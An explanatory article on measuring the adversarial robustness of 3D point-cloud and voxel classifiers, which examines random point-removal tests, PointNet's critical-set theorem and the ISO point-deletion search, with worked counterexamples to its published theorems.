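# Measuring the robustness of 3D neural networks on individual inputs, and whether earlier estimates were too high

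## 3D inputs, 3D networks and what robustness on one input means

A 3D neural network takes a description of an object's shape in space and assigns it a class, such as car or chair. Laser scanners and depth cameras supply such data to self-driving cars, drones and other robots. The better networks classify most benchmark objects correctly, but small changes to the input can still make them misclassify an object. Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Robustness of 3D Deep Learning in an Adversarial Setting*, removed 32 of the 2,048 points representing a man in a winter coat and a beanie. PointNet, one of the standard networks, then classified him as a plant. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example.

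Pointwise robustness is the smallest change to one given input that alters the network's answer. Here "pointwise" refers to the whole input, not to a single 3D point. Nobody can compute it exactly for realistic networks, so researchers estimate it. Wicker and Kwiatkowska argued that the usual estimate, which came from deleting points at random, was far too high. Judging that claim requires knowing what the estimate measures and whether it can be too high or too low.

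### Two ways to describe a shape

A point cloud is an unordered set of points in 3D space that represents an object or a scene. Each point has three coordinates and sometimes other values such as colour. *Vision meets Robotics*, by Geiger, Lenz and colleagues, reports that the laser scanner used for KITTI, a public collection of driving data from Karlsruhe, records about 120,000 points per turn. Because the points are unordered, a network can receive a cloud of n points in n! different orders, and it should give the same answer for all of them.

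A voxel grid is a cube divided into small cells, each holding the probability that something occupies it. *VoxNet* (Maturana and Scherer, 2015) uses a grid of 32 × 32 × 32 cells (32,768 in total) and fills it by tracing each laser beam through the cube. A beam that ends in a cell is evidence that the cell is full, and one that passes through is evidence that it is empty. In one version, every cell starts at a probability of 0.5, a single hit raises it to about 0.8, and a single pass-through lowers it to about 0.2. Cells that no beam has reached stay at 0.5, so the grid distinguishes empty space from unseen space, unlike a bare point cloud. A simpler version, the hit grid, stores 1 for every cell with a hit and 0 for the rest. Both versions lose detail because everything inside one cell (10 cm wide in some of the experiments) is merged into a single number.

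PointNet works on the raw cloud. Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, apply the same small network h to every point separately, and h turns the point's coordinates into a longer list of numbers, its features. In the version that Wicker and Kwiatkowska analysed, each point ends up with 1,024 of them. Max pooling then combines the features of all points by keeping the largest value in each dimension, and a classifier M turns the one remaining list into an answer:

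N({x₁, …, xₙ}) = M( max( h(x₁), …, h(xₙ) ) )

The maximum is the same for all n! orderings of the points. Ignoring two small networks that align the data beforehand, at most 1,024 points are needed to supply the maximum values, and removing a point that supplies none of them does not change the output. Early claims that PointNet is robust were based on the critical set, the points whose individual removal changes the pooled features.

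In VoxNet, two layers of learned filters slide over the grid and compute features for each small region. Max pooling then keeps the largest value in every 2 × 2 × 2 block, and fully connected layers choose the class. This pooling is local, whereas PointNet pools over the whole object at once. Wicker and Kwiatkowska still write both networks as N(x) = M(L(x)), where L covers the features and the pooling and M is the final classifier. This shared form is useful for testing because a change to the input can alter the output only if it alters L(x).

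### The objects in the tests

Most of the evidence comes from ModelNet, a dataset of 151,128 computer-aided design (CAD) models in 660 categories that Wu, Song and colleagues (2014) collected online for *3D ShapeNets*. Later work mostly uses two subsets, ModelNet10 and ModelNet40, with 10 and 40 categories. The ModelNet40 benchmark in the PointNet paper has 12,311 models, 9,843 of them for training, and Qi and colleagues report an accuracy of 89.2% for PointNet and 85.9% for VoxNet. *Topo-ADV* (2026), which introduces an attack on the topology of shapes, still includes ModelNet40 and PointNet in its tests.

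CAD models are complete and clean, but a roadside scanner never sees the front and back of a car at once. Wicker and Kwiatkowska therefore added a set of real objects. They extracted 5,000 point clouds from KITTI's driving scans, using boxes drawn by human annotators, and trained networks to classify them as car, truck or other. PointNet scored 73.0% on this task and VoxNet 71.5%. The task is still easier than classifying everything scanned on a street, because they kept only boxes with enough points to make the object easy to recognise.

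### Defining the smallest change

Write N(x) for the network's answer on input x, and d(x, x′) for the distance between x and a changed version x′. The pointwise robustness of N at x is

ρ(x) = min { d(x, x′) : N(x′) ≠ N(x) }

*Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) gives essentially this definition for images. It uses an infimum instead of a minimum because, when changes are continuous, successful ones can get ever closer to the threshold without any being the smallest. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) calls the same quantity the maximum safe radius, the distance below which the network's answer does not change.

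The definition compares the network's answers with each other, not with the correct label. A network that classifies a truck as a car, and keeps doing so however the points move, has high pointwise robustness on that truck. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observe in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that papers often count only inputs that the network classifies correctly before perturbation, but that the practice varies.

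The number is also meaningful only once the distance d is chosen. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (Naderi and Bajić, 2023) lists the usual distances for point clouds, but rotation needs a separate one.

| Distance | What it measures | Changes it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Count (ℓ₀) | How many points someone removed, added or changed | Missing or spurious points |
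| Largest shift (ℓ∞) | How far the most displaced point moved | Small errors in every measurement |
| Total shift (ℓ₂) | Square root of the sum of all squared shifts | Movement spread over many points |
| Hausdorff distance | Largest gap between a point in one cloud and its nearest neighbour in the other | Clouds of unequal size |
| Chamfer distance | Sum of the squared gaps, in both directions | Clouds of unequal size |
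| Rotation angle | Degrees of turn | A turned object or sensor |

These distances can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. Suppose a cloud has 1,000 points. Moving one point by 10 cm gives a count of 1, a largest shift of 10 cm and a total shift of 10 cm. Moving every point by 1 cm gives a count of 1,000, a largest shift of 1 cm and a total shift of about 32 cm. A network can therefore look robust under one measure and fragile under another, and there is no fixed rate for converting between them.

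The shift distances pair each point with its own displaced copy, so they cannot compare clouds of unequal size. Hausdorff and Chamfer distances can, but they measure a deletion only by the distance from the deleted point to the nearest remaining one. In a dense cloud that distance is close to zero, even if the deletion changes the network's prediction. The number of deleted points is therefore a better measure of removal.

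Rotation poses the opposite problem, because it moves points without changing the shape. A 5° turn moves a point half an object's length from the axis by about 4.4% of the object's length. By comparison, the largest shift in one set of guarantees in *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (2021) was 0.01, roughly 1% of the object's size. The same paper cites an attack that succeeded 95% of the time with 3D rotations as small as ±2.81°. An evaluation that limits only the shifts would have excluded many such rotations as too large.

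An evaluation therefore has to state its perturbation budget, meaning the kind and size of change it allows, such as the removal of up to 5% of the points. Researchers have not settled on one kind. *3D-ANC* (2025), a paper on defences, still lists ℓ₀, ℓ₂, ℓ∞ and Chamfer distance.

### Why methods from images transfer badly

The most popular attacks on image classifiers minimise the largest or the total change, and tend to alter nearly every pixel by a tiny amount. Wicker and Kwiatkowska argue that this makes little sense in 3D. In a voxel grid, it would give every empty cell a slight probability of containing something. In a point cloud, which people already find hard to read, it would move every point in its own direction, and unless the movements were negligible, they could destroy the structure by which a person recognises the object.

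The objection is strong for voxel grids. A cell in a hit grid holds 0 or 1, so no sensor reading will produce 0.03. The objection is weaker for point clouds because real scanners do disturb every point. The KITTI scanner measures distance to an accuracy of 2 cm, which is half a percent of the length of a four-metre car. Small shifts of all points at once are part of ordinary operation, and a network that cannot tolerate them has a problem. The objection still holds against large shifts of all points.

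Wicker and Kwiatkowska count removed points instead. They look for the smallest removal that changes the network's answer, or equivalently the largest subset x′ of the cloud x for which N(x′) ≠ N(x). Points also go missing in practice, because objects hide one another and sensors lose readings. The problem is very hard to solve exactly. There are roughly 10⁷⁰ ways to choose 32 points out of 2,048, which is too many to try.

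### What an attack shows and what a proof shows

Because the true minimum is out of reach, evaluations bracket it:

certified lower bound ≤ ρ(x) ≤ size of the smallest successful attack

The right-hand side is an upper bound on robustness. If removing 20 points changes the answer, the smallest number of removals that would change it is 20 or less. The left-hand side is a lower bound, a size of change below which the answer is guaranteed to stay the same, by proof or with stated statistical confidence. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) points out that lower bounds are harder to obtain, because any successful attack gives an upper bound, while a lower bound has to cover every possible change below that size, including those nobody has thought of. Both bounds apply only to the input they were computed for.

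Not everyone uses the labels this way. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) uses "lower bound" for what attacks establish, so checking whether a figure came from an attack or from a guarantee is safer than relying on its label.

Suppose a network misclassifies a traffic cone of 1,000 points exactly when all twelve points at the tip are deleted. The true minimum is then 12. A tester who deletes points in random order needs about 944 deletions to have an even chance of removing all twelve, and would report that the network survives the loss of most of the cone. A second tester, who suspects the tip but also deletes eight points that don't matter, reports 20. A third proves that deleting five points or fewer can never change the answer. All three results are valid bounds on the minimum, with 5 ≤ 12 ≤ 20 ≤ 944, but the random tester's upper bound is nearly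 eighty times too high. Real networks usually fail on many different sets of points, so the gap may be smaller, but any error from a weak search will still be an overestimate.

Now suppose the first tester sets a budget of 50 points and tries a million random deletions of that size. The chance that any of them includes all twelve tip points is less than one in ten billion. The search will almost certainly fail, even though the true minimum is still 12, well within the budget. Carlini and colleagues give a less extreme example, in which a system fails once in a billion cases and a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. A failed search may not even mean that the network's failures are rare, since attacks often fail because people apply them incorrectly.

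A search that works well on most networks can also work badly on a particular one. Bastani and colleagues retrained a network for handwritten digits on adversarial examples from one search algorithm. The network had become more robust when measured with that algorithm, but not when measured with a second one that found closer adversarial examples. Retraining had improved its resistance only to the first search, whereas ρ(x) is defined over all possible searches.

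The tester's access to the network also affects how close a search comes to the true minimum, though it doesn't change the minimum itself. A white-box attack has full access to the network, including its structure and weights. A black-box attack can only submit inputs and read the outputs, which may be class probabilities or just the chosen class. A white-box tester can do everything a black-box tester can, so white-box searches should find changes at least as small. Carlini and colleagues treat a worse white-box result as a sign that the white-box attack needs repair.

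### From single inputs to a curve

Ordinary accuracy is the share of test objects that a network classifies correctly. It doesn't measure how small a change to each object would cause an error. Suppose a test set has five objects. The network misclassifies one from the start, and for the other four, the smallest numbers of removed points that cause an error are 3, 8, 12 and 40. Accuracy is 80% with nothing removed, 60% at a budget of 3 points, 40% at 8, 20% at 12 and zero at 40. A second network could also start at 80% but stay there until 200 points were removed.

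We can turn the minima for single inputs into a curve of accuracy against budget by sorting them and counting, at each budget, the correctly classified objects whose minimum is larger. Bastani and colleagues use the complementary figure, adversarial frequency, which is the share of inputs whose minimum is at or below a threshold. They also use adversarial severity, the average minimum among those inputs, because two networks can fail equally often while one fails at much smaller changes.

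The true minima are unknown, so in practice researchers use the sizes of successful attacks instead. These give adversarial accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly under a stated attack and budget. Each attack size is at least as large as the true minimum, so the adversarial accuracy curve can lie above the true curve but never below it. Certified lower bounds give certified accuracy, which can be too low but not too high because it counts only the correct answers guaranteed to hold within the budget.

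Averaging can itself overstate robustness when testers use several attacks. Suppose one attack defeats the network on half of the objects and another defeats it on the other half. A table with one row per attack would show 50% accuracy in both rows. If testers instead use the most successful attack for each object, as Carlini and colleagues recommend, the accuracy is zero.

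## The random-removal test behind the early claims of robustness

The early evidence on missing points came from random removal, in which a tester deletes points at random and measures how much accuracy falls. Qi and colleagues applied this test to PointNet in a 2016 preprint, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2017. When they deleted half of the points, the network lost less than four percentage points of accuracy. They explained this result with a theorem about the critical set, and used the theorem and the test together to argue that PointNet was robust.

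### The theorem about critical points

Write K for the width of PointNet's pooling layer, 1,024 in the standard version. Theorem 2 of the PointNet paper describes how a cloud S can change without altering the K maxima. For every S there is a critical set C and a larger set U, the upper-bound shape, such that

N(T) = N(S) whenever C ⊆ T ⊆ U, and |C| ≤ K.

In words, anyone can delete points outside C and add points from U, and the network's answer stays the same. (The name "upper-bound shape" has nothing to do with upper bounds on robustness.)

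In the proof, C consists of one point for each dimension, chosen because it supplies the maximum there. C therefore has at most K points, and they produce the same maxima on their own. A new point belongs to U if none of its features exceeds the current maximum in its dimension. If no two points tie for a maximum, C contains exactly the points whose individual removal changes the pooled features. In Qi and colleagues' pictures, C roughly traces the skeleton of the object.

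The guarantee is exact and holds for any classifier after the pooling layer. Dovrat, Lang and Avidan (2018) ran an experiment in *Learning to Sample* that supports it. They kept only the 512 points of each 1,024-point cloud that supplied the most maxima, and the accuracy of a simple PointNet stayed at 87.3%. The critical set averaged 429 points, so in most clouds it would have fit in the half they kept. When they kept only 64 points in the same way, accuracy fell to 45.6%.

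However, the theorem's limit of K critical points is no help for a cloud of 1,024 points when K is also 1,024, because every point could then be critical. The evidence that the real number is smaller comes from experiments. The theorem's guarantee also depends on which points are deleted, rather than how many. Deleting a single point may remove a critical one, so the theorem alone gives no certified lower bound on how many points can safely go missing.

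### An example with five points

Suppose a cloud has five points with three features each.

| Point | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| E | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Suppose also that the classifier answers "chair" when the three maxima add up to more than 2. Here they add up to 2.3.

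Points A, B and D supply the maxima, so they form the critical set. Removing points C and E still leaves the classifier with 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Adding a sixth point with features 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 would not change these values either, so that point lies in the upper-bound shape.

Deleting B changes the pooled features only slightly. Point C has the next largest value in the second dimension, so the maximum there drops from 0.8 to 0.7. The sum falls to 2.2 and the answer is still "chair". Deleting A lowers the first maximum from 0.9 to 0.5 and the sum to 1.9, and the answer changes. Both points are critical, and the theorem doesn't distinguish between them. In *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018) criticise the theorem because it identifies a subset but doesn't rank the points.

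The critical set also changes as points disappear. Once B is gone, C supplies a maximum and becomes critical. Deleting both B and C lowers the second maximum to 0.3 and the sum to 1.8, which changes the answer, although deleting either one alone would not. The theorem covers the deletion of C from the full cloud, but not what happens to the answer after a critical point is gone.

### What the tests found

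Qi and colleagues sampled 1,024 points from the surface of each ModelNet40 object. A PointNet without the alignment networks classified 87.1% of the complete point clouds correctly. Removing half the points at random lowered its accuracy by 3.8 percentage points. The drop was 2.4 percentage points when furthest sampling chose the remaining half. This method picks points one at a time, each as far as possible from those already picked, and so covers the object more evenly.

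They also added outliers, stray points scattered uniformly through the sphere around the object. Accuracy stayed above 80% when outliers made up 20% of the points, provided the network had seen outliers in training. That condition fits the theorem, which guarantees robustness only to added points inside the upper-bound shape, because a stray point can easily land outside it.

With half the points missing, VoxNet's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 46.0%, even though it averaged its scores over 12 views of each object. PointNet, using a single view, lost only 3.7 percentage points in the same comparison. Qi and colleagues attributed the difference to PointNet's reliance on critical points. VoxNet's voxel grid probably contributed too, because with only 1,024 points for 32,768 cells, many deletions will have emptied a cell.

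Other groups obtained similar results for PointNet. Zheng and colleagues measured 87.7% accuracy after randomly deleting 200 of 1,024 points, and more than 80% after deleting 600. *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2019) also found PointNet robust to the random loss of up to 200 points.

The successor network, PointNet++, did better still. Qi and colleagues designed it to group nearby points, apply a small PointNet to each group, and repeat this on the results. This captures finer detail, but in a sparse cloud a group may contain very few points. They therefore trained the network with random dropout, drawing a rate between 0 and 95% for each training cloud and deleting each point with that probability. The network lost less than one percentage point of accuracy when the test clouds were cut from 1,024 points to 256.

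A version with one group size and no dropout failed on sparse clouds, and adding dropout to its training fixed the problem. So the result owes a good deal to training on the same kind of deletion that the test used, not just to the network's design. Theorem 2 as stated can't account for the result, because Zheng and colleagues point out that it applies to networks that take one maximum over separately processed points, not to more complicated structures.

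### Why random deletions rarely do harm

In clouds of 2,048 points, Wicker and Kwiatkowska found that PointNet typically had 450 to 500 critical points. Take 480 as a round figure and delete 32 points at random. The expected number of critical points among them is

32 × 480 / 2,048 = 7.5.

Even a small random deletion has only about a one in 5,500 chance of missing every critical point, so the theorem's guarantee almost never applies.

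If 429 of 1,024 points are critical, deleting 512 at random removes about 215 of the critical ones, and the chance that all 429 survive is below one in 10²⁰⁰. *Synthetic LiDAR Data Generation and Deterministic Downsampling for Point Cloud Classification* (2026) still cites the 3.8-point drop as proof that PointNet is robust as long as the critical points remain. But they did not all remain in that test, so the theorem can't explain why the drop was so small.

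A better explanation is that other points' features replace those of a removed critical point. In each dimension where that point supplied the maximum, the second-largest value becomes the new maximum. Neighbouring points on the same surface tend to have similar features, so the new maximum is often close to the old one. Zhang and colleagues use the gap between the two values to estimate how much a deletion matters.

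Dovrat and colleagues deleted the entire critical set of every test object. PointNet's accuracy fell only from 89.2% to 87.7%, and they concluded that "the critical set is not that critical". They attributed the small drop to redundancy. PointNet uses the 1,024 numbers from its pooling layer to choose among only 40 classes, so many different sets of numbers lead to the same answer.

Replacement has limits, however. Zheng and colleagues deleted 200 points in rounds, recalculating before each round which points supplied the most maxima, so they also removed points that had replaced those already deleted. PointNet's accuracy dropped to 58.1%, compared with 87.7% after 200 random deletions. Dovrat and colleagues had removed more than twice as many points on average and done far less damage, but they removed them all at once.

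A random tester almost never makes such a coordinated choice. Random deletions spread over the whole object and leave neighbours behind nearly everywhere.

Wicker and Kwiatkowska's version of the random test deleted points from each object in a single random order until the network's answer changed. For a cloud of 2,048 points, this examines at most 2,047 of the 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible subsets. The test does not look for the smallest number of deletions that would change the answer, and their targeted search needed far fewer.

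They also reversed the original argument about the critical set. A small critical set is harder to hit by chance, but it leaves an attacker with fewer points to consider. *Beyond Defenses* (2026) also treats max pooling's dependence on a few critical points as a weakness. Relying on few points may not help with ordinary data either. Ren, Yang and Velipasalar (2025), in *DG-MVP*, trained three networks on CAD models and tested them on real indoor scans. Accuracy rose with the number of points kept after pooling, from PointNet++, which kept about 95 of 1,024, to GDANet, a later network, which kept about 221. Three networks are too few to establish a rule, and they differ in other ways.

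### Random removal as a model of sensor dropout

Random removal measures the accuracy to expect when a sensor loses each reading independently and with the same probability. The average over random deletions is the right figure for this kind of loss, because a subset whose removal is harmful hardly matters if it is almost never removed by chance.

However, average accuracy doesn't show how many individual answers changed or how much the results varied between classes. Deleting points can correct mistakes as well as cause them. Zheng and colleagues raised PointNet's accuracy to 91.4% by deleting points that their method scored as unhelpful. A net fall of 3.8 percentage points therefore means that at least 3.8% of the answers changed, and possibly more. Individual classes can also fare much worse than the average. PointNet recognised only 16% of the cars when Dovrat and colleagues kept 64 points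 per object by furthest sampling, compared with 91% when a network they had trained for the purpose chose the 64 points.

The result also depends on the density of the training data. Dovrat and colleagues found that a PointNet trained and tested on 64 points per object, chosen by furthest sampling, reached 86.1% accuracy. A simpler PointNet trained on full clouds reached 49.4% on clouds thinned in the same way. The slight difference between the two versions is far too small to explain the gap. Evidently, the 64 points kept most of the shape information, but the network trained on full clouds could not use it.

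The early result does not carry over to newer networks either. In *Low-Density 3D Point Cloud Classification*, Ben Jmaa and Chaieb (2026) trained several networks on full ModelNet40 clouds, then thinned the test clouds at random from 1,024 points to 64. PointNet++'s accuracy fell from 92.4% to 35.5%. DGCNN, which builds a graph of neighbouring points, fell from 93.3% to 4.6%, and the more recent PointMLP fell from 94.1% to 4.3%. Random guessing among the 40 classes would score 2.5%. DGCNN had looked robust in Zheng and colleagues' tests, at 89% to 91%, but those tests compared random deletions of at most 200 points. Ben Jmaa and Chaieb report that their own variant of PointNet++, which gathers points from larger neighbourhoods, stays above 90% across the densities they tested.

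Real sensors rarely lose points so evenly. When an object blocks the view of one side of a car, it hides all the points on that side, including neighbours that could have made up for one another's loss. One network in *A Robust Point Cloud Analysis Framework Inspired By Primary Visual Cortex* (2026) scored 89.5% on ModelNet40 with only 128 points left per object, but 60.7% under the strongest occlusion in the same set of tests.

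## Searching for the smallest removal that changes the answer

Wicker and Kwiatkowska's search algorithm, Iterative Salience Occlusion (ISO), looks for the small, harmful removals that random deletion almost never finds. It deletes critical points one at a time until the network makes a mistake, then restores every point it did not need to delete.

Wicker and Kwiatkowska also stated as theorems that ISO can work without access to a PointNet's weights and that it finds the smallest possible removal if it runs to the end. Neither theorem holds as stated. The counterexamples below are tiny, unpublished networks made by hand, and each can be checked with a few sums.

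### The objective and the loop

For a cloud x, ISO tries to solve

minimise |x| − |x′| over all x′ ⊆ x with N(x′) ≠ N(x)

where |x| is the number of points in x. Write y for the correct class, which the network gives for the full cloud, and N_y(x′) for its confidence, the probability it assigns to y when it sees x′. The algorithm then works as follows.

1. Start with the full cloud, x′ = x.
2. Find the critical set of x′ and put its points in an order not yet tried, based on how much each one matters.
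3. Go through the points in that order. Delete a point if N_y does not rise when it goes, and otherwise leave it in. Stop as soon as the answer is no longer y.
4. Go through the deleted points and return each one whose return leaves the answer wrong.
5. If the answer is still y, go back to step 2 with the thinned cloud. If the answer is wrong and time remains, start again from the full cloud with a new order.

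Step 2 cuts the candidate points in a ModelNet cloud from 2,048 to about 480, since deleting any other point on its own changes nothing. It has to run again after each unsuccessful pass, because other points become critical once the original critical points are removed.

The user chooses the stopping condition, which can be any misclassification, a particular wrong class, a given fall in confidence or a time limit. The published pseudocode runs the loop *while* this condition holds, but the accompanying text calls it a termination condition, so the loop must be meant to run *until* it holds. The pseudocode also discards a successful removal when it restarts. Wicker and Kwiatkowska mention that a slight change would make it return the best removal found, and any search over many orders needs that change.

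### A run by hand

This example reuses the five-point cloud from the earlier explanation of the critical set. The network outputs "chair" when the three pooled maxima add up to more than 2, and we assume that its confidence rises with the sum. The critical points are A, B and D, and we assume that step 2 orders them B, D, A.

| Action | Points present | Maxima | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
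| Start | A, B, C, D, E | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 | 2.3 | chair |
| Delete B | A, C, D, E | 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 | 2.2 | chair |
| Delete D | A, C, E | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 | 2.1 | chair |
| Delete A | C, E | 0.5, 0.7, 0.5 | 1.7 | not chair |
| Return B | B, C, E | 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 | 1.8 | not chair |
| Return D | B, C, D, E | 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 | 1.9 | not chair |
| Try to return A | A, B, C, D, E | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 | 2.3 | chair |

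Every deletion lowers the confidence, so ISO accepts all three. It can then restore B and D while the prediction stays wrong, but restoring A would correct it. ISO therefore returns a removal of one point, which is the true minimum.

Without step 4, the algorithm would have returned three points. Naderi and Bajić's survey omits this step from its summary of the algorithm, so a tester who implemented that summary would get larger removals and therefore a higher estimate of robustness.

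### Irreducible is not the same as smallest

Step 4 does not guarantee the smallest removal. In the same cloud, deleting B and C together also changes the answer, but deleting either one alone does not. The pair therefore cannot be reduced point by point, even though deleting A alone is enough. ISO avoids this pair only because C is not critical at the start.

*MiSS* (Xing and Lagniez, 2026) draws a similar distinction in explaining 3D classifiers. It divides a point cloud into regions and looks for a small set of them that is enough to preserve the network's answer. Checking that every region in the set is needed shows that no smaller part of the set is enough, but only if adding regions to a sufficient set always leaves it sufficient. Even then, a different set could be smaller.

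The corresponding assumption for ISO is that deleting more points never corrects an error. Zheng and colleagues' tests on PointNet showed that real networks violate this assumption.

When the assumption fails, one pass of step 4 may not even produce an irreducible removal. Suppose ISO has deleted p, q and r, and the network errs only when the missing points are all three, p and r, or r alone. ISO first tries to return p. With only q and r missing, the answer is correct, so p stays out. ISO then returns q but cannot return r. The final removal is p and r, although removing r alone would have been enough. Repeating step 4 until no more points can be returned would fix this, but the result could still be larger than the true minimum.

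### Extending the critical set to voxel grids

A point in a PointNet either supplies one of the pooled maxima or it doesn't, but the cells in VoxNet don't divide so clearly. Wicker and Kwiatkowska first define a cell as critical if its activation after the convolution layers is at least as large as any other in its pooling neighbourhood. But the convolutions blend neighbouring cells, so removing almost any occupied cell changes the features slightly. Every cell would therefore be critical by the test they use for PointNet.

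They therefore use these activations to give each cell a continuous salience score, and count the top 25% of cells as critical. They chose this share to match PointNet, where roughly a quarter of the points are critical.

The 25% cut-off is a convention, and a voxel just below it may matter almost as much as one just above it. In a PointNet, by contrast, deleting one non-critical point provably leaves the output unchanged. If a grid has 400 occupied voxels, the first pass considers the 100 most salient. If ISO deletes all 100 without causing an error, the second pass considers the top 75 of the remaining 300. Later passes consider the less salient voxels, but the search can easily miss a small removal that combines a voxel from the top quarter with one from the bottom.

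A poor choice of cut-off can make ISO slower or its removals larger, but it cannot produce a false success, because ISO runs the network on the thinned grid and confirms that the answer is wrong.

### Working from the outputs alone

Finding the critical set normally requires white-box access, because the tester must see which points supply the maxima. For a PointNet, the outputs are enough if all weights in the final classifier M are non-zero (Theorem 1). The tester deletes each point in turn and checks whether the output changes. According to the proof, it changes if and only if the point is critical.

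The second half of that argument is sound. If deleting a point leaves the pooled features unchanged, M receives the same input and gives the same output, so any point whose deletion changes the output must be critical. The first half is wrong because changing a pooled feature may not change the output, even when every weight is non-zero.

One reason is that PointNet's classifier uses rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero when their input is negative. Suppose that M has a single hidden unit, max(0, l₁ + l₂ − 2), and that the pooled features l₁ and l₂ are 0.9 and 0.8. The unit outputs zero. Deleting the point that supplies 0.8 might lower l₂ to 0.7, but the unit still outputs zero, so M's output stays the same.

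In a layer with hundreds of units, all of them would have to be switched off for the change to disappear in this way. But changes can also cancel out. For example, one unit might compute l₁ + l₂ and another l₁ + 2l₂, with both features positive. If the next layer doubles the first and subtracts the second, the result is l₁, so l₂ has no effect even though every weight is non-zero.

The theorem also requires "output" to mean the class probabilities. A tester who sees only the chosen class would miss point B in the example above, because the answer is still "chair" after it is deleted. They also could not apply the acceptance rule in step 3, which compares confidences.

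In a corrected version of the theorem, the black-box test would find some critical points and never report a false one. The points it misses have no effect when deleted alone, so skipping them matters little at that moment, though they may matter in combination. In the KITTI experiments, the two versions of ISO reduced accuracy by the same amount at every level of removal that Wicker and Kwiatkowska list. The main drawback of the black-box version was its speed, as it took 24.28 seconds per object on PointNet, compared with 5.06 for the white-box version. A white-box tester can identify all the points that supply maxima from one run of the network, whereas a black-box tester needs a separate run for each point, or 2,048 runs for a full ModelNet cloud.

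### Does trying every order find the minimum?

According to Theorem 2, ISO finds the smallest removal for any network of the form M(L(x)) if it runs until step 2 has produced every possible order of the critical set. Wicker and Kwiatkowska argue that trying every order is an exhaustive search, which must find an adversarial example if one exists, and that step 4 then strips out all unnecessary deletions. The theorem fails for three separate reasons.

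**The acceptance rule can block every order.** Take three points with two features each, a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0, 0). Let the network's confidence in "chair" be

0.2 + 0.6 · max(0, l₁ + l₂) − 0.8 · max(0, l₁ + l₂ − 1)

and let it answer "chair" when this exceeds 0.5.

| Points present | l₁ | l₂ | Confidence in "chair" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | chair |
| b, c | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | chair |
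| a, c | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | chair |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | not chair |

The critical points are a and b. Deleting either one alone raises the confidence from 0.6 to 0.8, so ISO rejects both deletions, whichever it tries first. The network errs when both points are deleted, but ISO never tests that cloud, so it tries every order without finding this adversarial example.

**The smallest removal may include points that are not yet critical**, even when every accepted deletion lowers the confidence. For example, an input might have four points with three features each: P = (1, 0, 0), Q = (0.5, 0, 0), R = (0, 1, 0) and S = (0, 0, 1). The network outputs "chair" when 4l₁ + l₂ + l₃ is more than 2, and its confidence rises with this score.

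The full cloud scores 6. No single deletion changes the answer, but deleting both P and Q lowers the score to 2 and changes it, so the minimum is two deletions. However, Q is not critical while P is present. The critical points are P, R and S, and ISO works through all three before looking for new ones. In each of the six possible orders, the answer changes only after all three are deleted, when Q alone remains and the score is 2. Restoring any one of them would then correct the answer, so ISO always reports three deletions.

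This case is more worrying because it can arise even when the network behaves normally. Q replaces P, just as neighbouring points replace one another when a PointNet's answer stays the same after random deletions. A version of ISO that recomputed the critical set after every deletion would find both P and Q.

**Tied points can leave the critical set empty.** Suppose the network computes a single feature, which is 0.9 for two points and 0.5 for a third, and answers "chair" when the maximum exceeds 0.6. Deleting both of the higher points changes the answer, but deleting only one leaves the maximum at 0.9, so neither is critical by Wicker and Kwiatkowska's definition and ISO has nothing to delete.

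Exact copies of a point are the simplest source of such ties. Wicker and Kwiatkowska define a cloud as a set and count only unique points, so copies cannot occur in their notation. But software usually stores a cloud as a list, and many programs require a fixed length. This is partly why Xing and Lagniez replace regions instead of deleting them. A tester could keep the length fixed by overwriting each deleted point with a copy of a remaining one. This has the same effect on a PointNet as a deletion, because a copy never changes a maximum. However, the copied point can no longer be critical, because it now has a duplicate.

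Qi and colleagues' original critical set avoids the problem because it includes a point for every maximum, even a tied one. If two points tie, ISO would delete the one in the set because the confidence does not rise, and the other would be critical on the next pass.

### What a real guarantee would cost

The simplest repair is to test every possible removal, starting with single points, then pairs, then triples, and to stop at the first one that causes an error. That removal must be a minimum because the search has already ruled out everything smaller. Even an unfinished search gives a certified lower bound. If no single point or pair changes the answer, for example, the minimum is at least three points.

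Suppose that a computer could test 10,000 versions of a 2,048-point cloud per second.

| Points removed | Combinations to test | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,048 | 0.2 seconds |
| 2 | 2.1 million | 3.5 minutes |
| 3 | 1.4 billion | 40 hours |
| 4 | 730 billion | 2.3 years |
| 5 | 300 trillion | 950 years |

Trying every order of the points in the critical set, as Theorem 2 requires, would take longer than trying every subset of the whole cloud. A critical set of 480 points can be ordered in about 10¹⁰⁸⁰ ways, while a cloud of 2,048 points has about 10⁶¹⁶ subsets. Many orders lead to the same subset, so most of the work would be repetition.

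For a PointNet, a tester can safely skip many subsets. Suppose the smallest removal is a set R and the search has deleted part of it. At least one of the remaining points in R must supply a maximum, alone or in a tie, since otherwise deleting the rest of R would have no effect. So a search will reach R if it tries every point that supplies a maximum, recomputes those points after each deletion, and never rejects a deletion because of the network's confidence. With 480 such points, it would test roughly 115,000 pairs instead of 2.1 million. But removals of 32 points would still have about 10⁵⁰ combinations. For VoxNet, this shortcut rules out almost no subsets, because nearly every occupied cell affects the features.

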